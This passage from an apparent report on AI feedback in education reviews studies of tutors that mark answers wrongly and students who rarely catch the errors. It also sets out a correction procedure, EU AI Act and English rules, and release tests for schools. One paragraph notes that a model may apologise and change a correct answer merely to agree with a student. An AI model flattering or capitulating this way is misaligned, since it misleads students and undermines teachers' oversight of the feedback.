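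The 65 students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions, 36 in an online survey and 29 in interviews, where they had to explain what they made of the feedback.

| First answer and its mark | Right on the later question, survey | Right on the later question, interview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong, marked right | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right, marked right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
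| Right, marked wrong | 36.3% | 61.7% |

These are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as the students' confidence, because researchers can't randomly assign people to write a wrong answer.

In the survey, an estimated 20% of students realised that their answer was wrong when it had been marked right, compared with 75% when it had been marked wrong. Many skipped the example answers after a positive mark. Others read them and decided that their own answer was similar enough.

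Marking a right answer wrong did no significant harm in the interviews, perhaps because having to explain their thinking protected the students. When students did get the later question wrong after this error, they had nearly always understood the code but described it badly. Li and colleagues therefore advise course designers to focus on reducing the number of wrong answers marked right. The course's instructors instead prioritised reducing the number of right answers marked wrong, because students' complaints about lost marks were easier to see.

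This advice may not fully apply to language models. The classifier gave only a mark, while a language model that rejects a right answer usually also gives a reason, and that reason may teach the student something false.

Students also tend to do what the feedback tells them. Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, examined 60 eighth-grade science essays that a program had checked for six key ideas. Students reworked an idea in 22 of the 24 cases where the program wrongly reported it as missing, but in only 15 of the 67 where it wrongly reported it as present. The students knew that the feedback might be wrong, and it showed the program's confidence in each judgement.

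Errors in a chatbot's explanations are hard to notice too. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a statistics chatbot. The 177 participants could check its answers in a textbook or online, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, and the errors did more harm to people who knew less about the subject.

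Wrong feedback doesn't always prevent learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to feedback on 12 mathematics problems that was always right, wrong half the time, always wrong or absent. Learners whose feedback was always right and those whose feedback was always wrong both gained significantly more than those without feedback. The researchers suggest that people noticed the constant errors and thought harder. This offers little reassurance about a system that is right 95% of the time, because its users have no particular reason to doubt the next message. The pre-test and post-test used identical questions, so some of the gain may come from remembering them.

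In an earlier experiment, described in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found that participants learned more from flawed explanations than from the correct answer alone, but less than from correct explanations.

### Why few complaints prove little

In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025), college students training as tutors could request feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo on their written answers. Of 332 learners who rated the feedback, 312 chose "helpful", 14 "not helpful" and 6 (1.8%) "incorrect".

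The 1.8% is a rate of reported errors, since the study didn't compare the ratings with an expert's check. If these learners had noticed errors as rarely as the statistics chatbot's users, six reports would mean about 40 errors, or 12% of the rated cases. The real figure could be far lower, because the tasks differed and some of the six reports may have been about correct feedback.

The same problem affects *WIP* (2025), a study of a GPT-4o tutor for electrical circuits. Only one of 66 student responses reported errors, although another student mentioned that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it showed as correct. Students will mostly complain about errors that are easy to see, like this one.

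### Helping students judge a message

General warnings have a small effect at best. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 study in which 199 students on a Canadian database course used a tutor built on GPT-4. Before using it, each student saw either its full standing instructions, a short summary of its goals or an unrelated text. For about half the students, the tutor also ended its replies with a reminder to check them for accuracy.

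Students answered a hard question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor often gave poor advice, and scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 while students' confidence rose. Scores fell by 0.05 with the reminder and 0.14 without it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Seeing the full instructions didn't protect scores, but it limited the rise in confidence.

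*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. When every message carries a warning, students can't use it to work out which messages to doubt. Shorter replies helped learners spot faulty logic, which is another reason to keep feedback brief.

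Specific praise may work better than a general warning. If the model wrongly accepts 6x + 4 − 2 = 16, "Correct!" gives the student nothing to check, but "Correct! You multiplied both terms in the brackets by 3" contradicts the student's own line. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest this kind of detail but haven't tested it. A worked solution after the attempt can also help. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), an AI tutor accepted a student's wrong answer, and the student realised the mistake only after the tutor showed example answers.

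A school should tell students and parents that an AI writes the feedback, whether a teacher reads it first, what information about the student it uses, and how often checks have found errors. Many students in Bo and colleagues' study asked for accuracy figures. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives students the right to see the data held about them and have errors corrected. The full prompt is less suitable to share because it may contain the solution.

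Every message needs a "This looks wrong" button, including messages that mark an answer correct. Complaints should go to a teacher, because a chatbot may just agree with the student. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that when a model apologises and changes its answer, students can't tell whether it has corrected a real mistake or is only agreeing with them.

In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher recommends regrading by hand whenever a student contests a grade. Students readily challenged the tool's grades and got points back, mostly because a screenshot had cut off their work or their writing was too faint. But students have little reason to contest points they didn't earn, so teachers also need to check a sample of the answers the AI accepted.

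### After somebody finds a fault

Suppose somebody has stored x = 7/3 as the solution to 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16. In this invented class, 38 students answer x = 1 and learn that they are wrong, while 22 answer x = 7/3 and receive praise. One of the 38 presses the button. The school can then take these steps:

1. **Stop the fault from spreading.** The program holds all new messages about this task for a teacher.
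2. **Trace it.** Somebody opens the saved prompt, the learner record as it was at the time, and the model version. Here the wrong solution is in the prompt. If the prompt had been correct, sending it again several times would show whether the model makes the mistake regularly.
3. **Find similar messages.** The search should look for the cause rather than the wording. All 60 prompts contained the false solution, but the messages to the two groups look nothing alike. Other solutions entered by the same person also need checking.
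4. **Repair the records.** A right answer recorded as wrong will have lowered the student's mastery estimate instead of raising it. The program recalculates all 60 estimates and removes any inferences based on the false verdicts.
5. **Tell everyone affected, including their teachers.** The 38 need to hear that x = 1 was right. The 22 need more help, for example: "We told you that x = 7/3 was right. That was our mistake. What does the 3 do to each term in the brackets?"
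6. **Test the repair.** The tester generates several new messages for both answers, and adds the case to the tests that every later version must pass.

If the school corrected only the message that drew the complaint, the 22 students with the bracket error would still believe their method works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Annex III of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists high-risk uses of AI. In education, they include deciding on admissions, assessing what level of education a person should receive, detecting cheating in tests, and evaluating learning outcomes. The last category explicitly covers evaluations that steer a student's learning, so it seems to include a tutor that uses estimates of mastery to choose the next exercise, even if the tutor never gives a grade.

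It is less clear whether formative feedback on a single answer counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A supplier could argue that a hint about brackets helps a student learn without evaluating what they have learned. The Act also exempts some systems on its high-risk list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their behaviour. Estimating a student's abilities from stored answers probably counts as profiling. A school or supplier should plan for personalised feedback to be high-risk unless it has official guidance or legal advice to the contrary.

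| Subject | What the supplier must do | What the school must do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level, maintain it and state it in the instructions | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Appoint trained people with the authority to do this |

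The Act requires a design that helps the people in charge stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. A school must tell students if a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A school that builds its own system also takes on the supplier's duties.

These duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

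### The rules in England

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, mainly for developers and suppliers. The standards are guidance, but they refer to binding laws such as the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. For a system that gives feedback, they include these expectations:

- The product records prompts and responses, and remembers what learners enter only if it is relevant to their learning or needed for monitoring.
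- The supplier tests new versions and models before release, and has evidence for its claims.
- The product gives hints first and shows a full solution only after a genuine attempt.
- It avoids flattery and unjustified confidence.
- The supplier carries out a risk assessment and a data protection impact assessment, and has a formal complaints procedure.

The standards don't set a maximum error rate for feedback either. They describe the complaints procedure as a way to resolve safety issues, and a supplier might not count a false explanation of brackets as one. A school should therefore get a written commitment that the procedure covers wrong feedback. The department is also working with the University of Oxford, through its *Call for Submissions*, to collect examples of how the standards apply in practice.

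In January 2026, the Department for Education announced in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* that teachers and companies would develop tutoring tools together from that summer term. Trials in secondary schools were due to begin later in the year, and the tools should be available to schools by the end of 2027. The department also promised benchmarks for quality, reliability and safety, but gave no date for them.

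The announcement cites evidence that one-to-one tutoring can speed up learning by about five months. *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) points out that this figure comes from studies of human tutors. Becky Francis, head of the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity behind the figure, said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

### Conditions for release

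Neither set of rules specifies when feedback is good enough to send, so a school has to set its own conditions. It makes sense to do this in two stages.

Before students receive any messages, even ones that a teacher has approved, these conditions should hold:

- A second person has worked through every task and its stored solution.
- Each profile detail has passed the removal test and the profile swap test.
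- In the consistency test, a teacher has reviewed every answer that received conflicting verdicts or errors, and someone has fixed the causes.
- The logs, the dispute button and the correction procedure work in a rehearsal with an invented fault.

Before messages go out without a teacher's approval, three more conditions apply:

- Reviewers have found no faults in 300 randomly chosen drafts.
- They have also found no missed mistakes in 300 drafts about wrong answers. A random sample may contain only 100 of these, and missed mistakes do the most harm.
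- The automated screen and the reviewers catch most planted errors.

This standard is strict, because a system with one faulty message in 500 has only about a 55% chance of producing 300 drafts without a fault. If the system fails, the school should find and fix the cause before drawing a new sample, because repeated sampling would eventually produce a faultless one by luck.

A subject teacher who didn't build the system should sign off on the accuracy and bias tests, and the person responsible for data protection should sign off on the learner record. A senior leader then signs off on the release and has the authority to stop the system. The supplier can provide test results, but its signature can't replace the school's.

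| What changes | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The model, teaching instructions or prompt template | All the tests, with teachers approving every message until the new samples are clean |
| A detail in the profile | The removal and profile swap tests, then the same approval period |
| The record format or the way the program summarises it | The replay of stored student histories, then the consistency test |
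| Tasks or solutions | The second person's check and at least four trial replies per task |
| The automated screen | The planted-error test |
| The age group, subject or language | The accuracy samples and the profile swap test, with work from the new group |

A supplier may update its model without telling the school, so the contract should require advance notice. If an unannounced version appears in the log, teachers should go back to approving every message that day.
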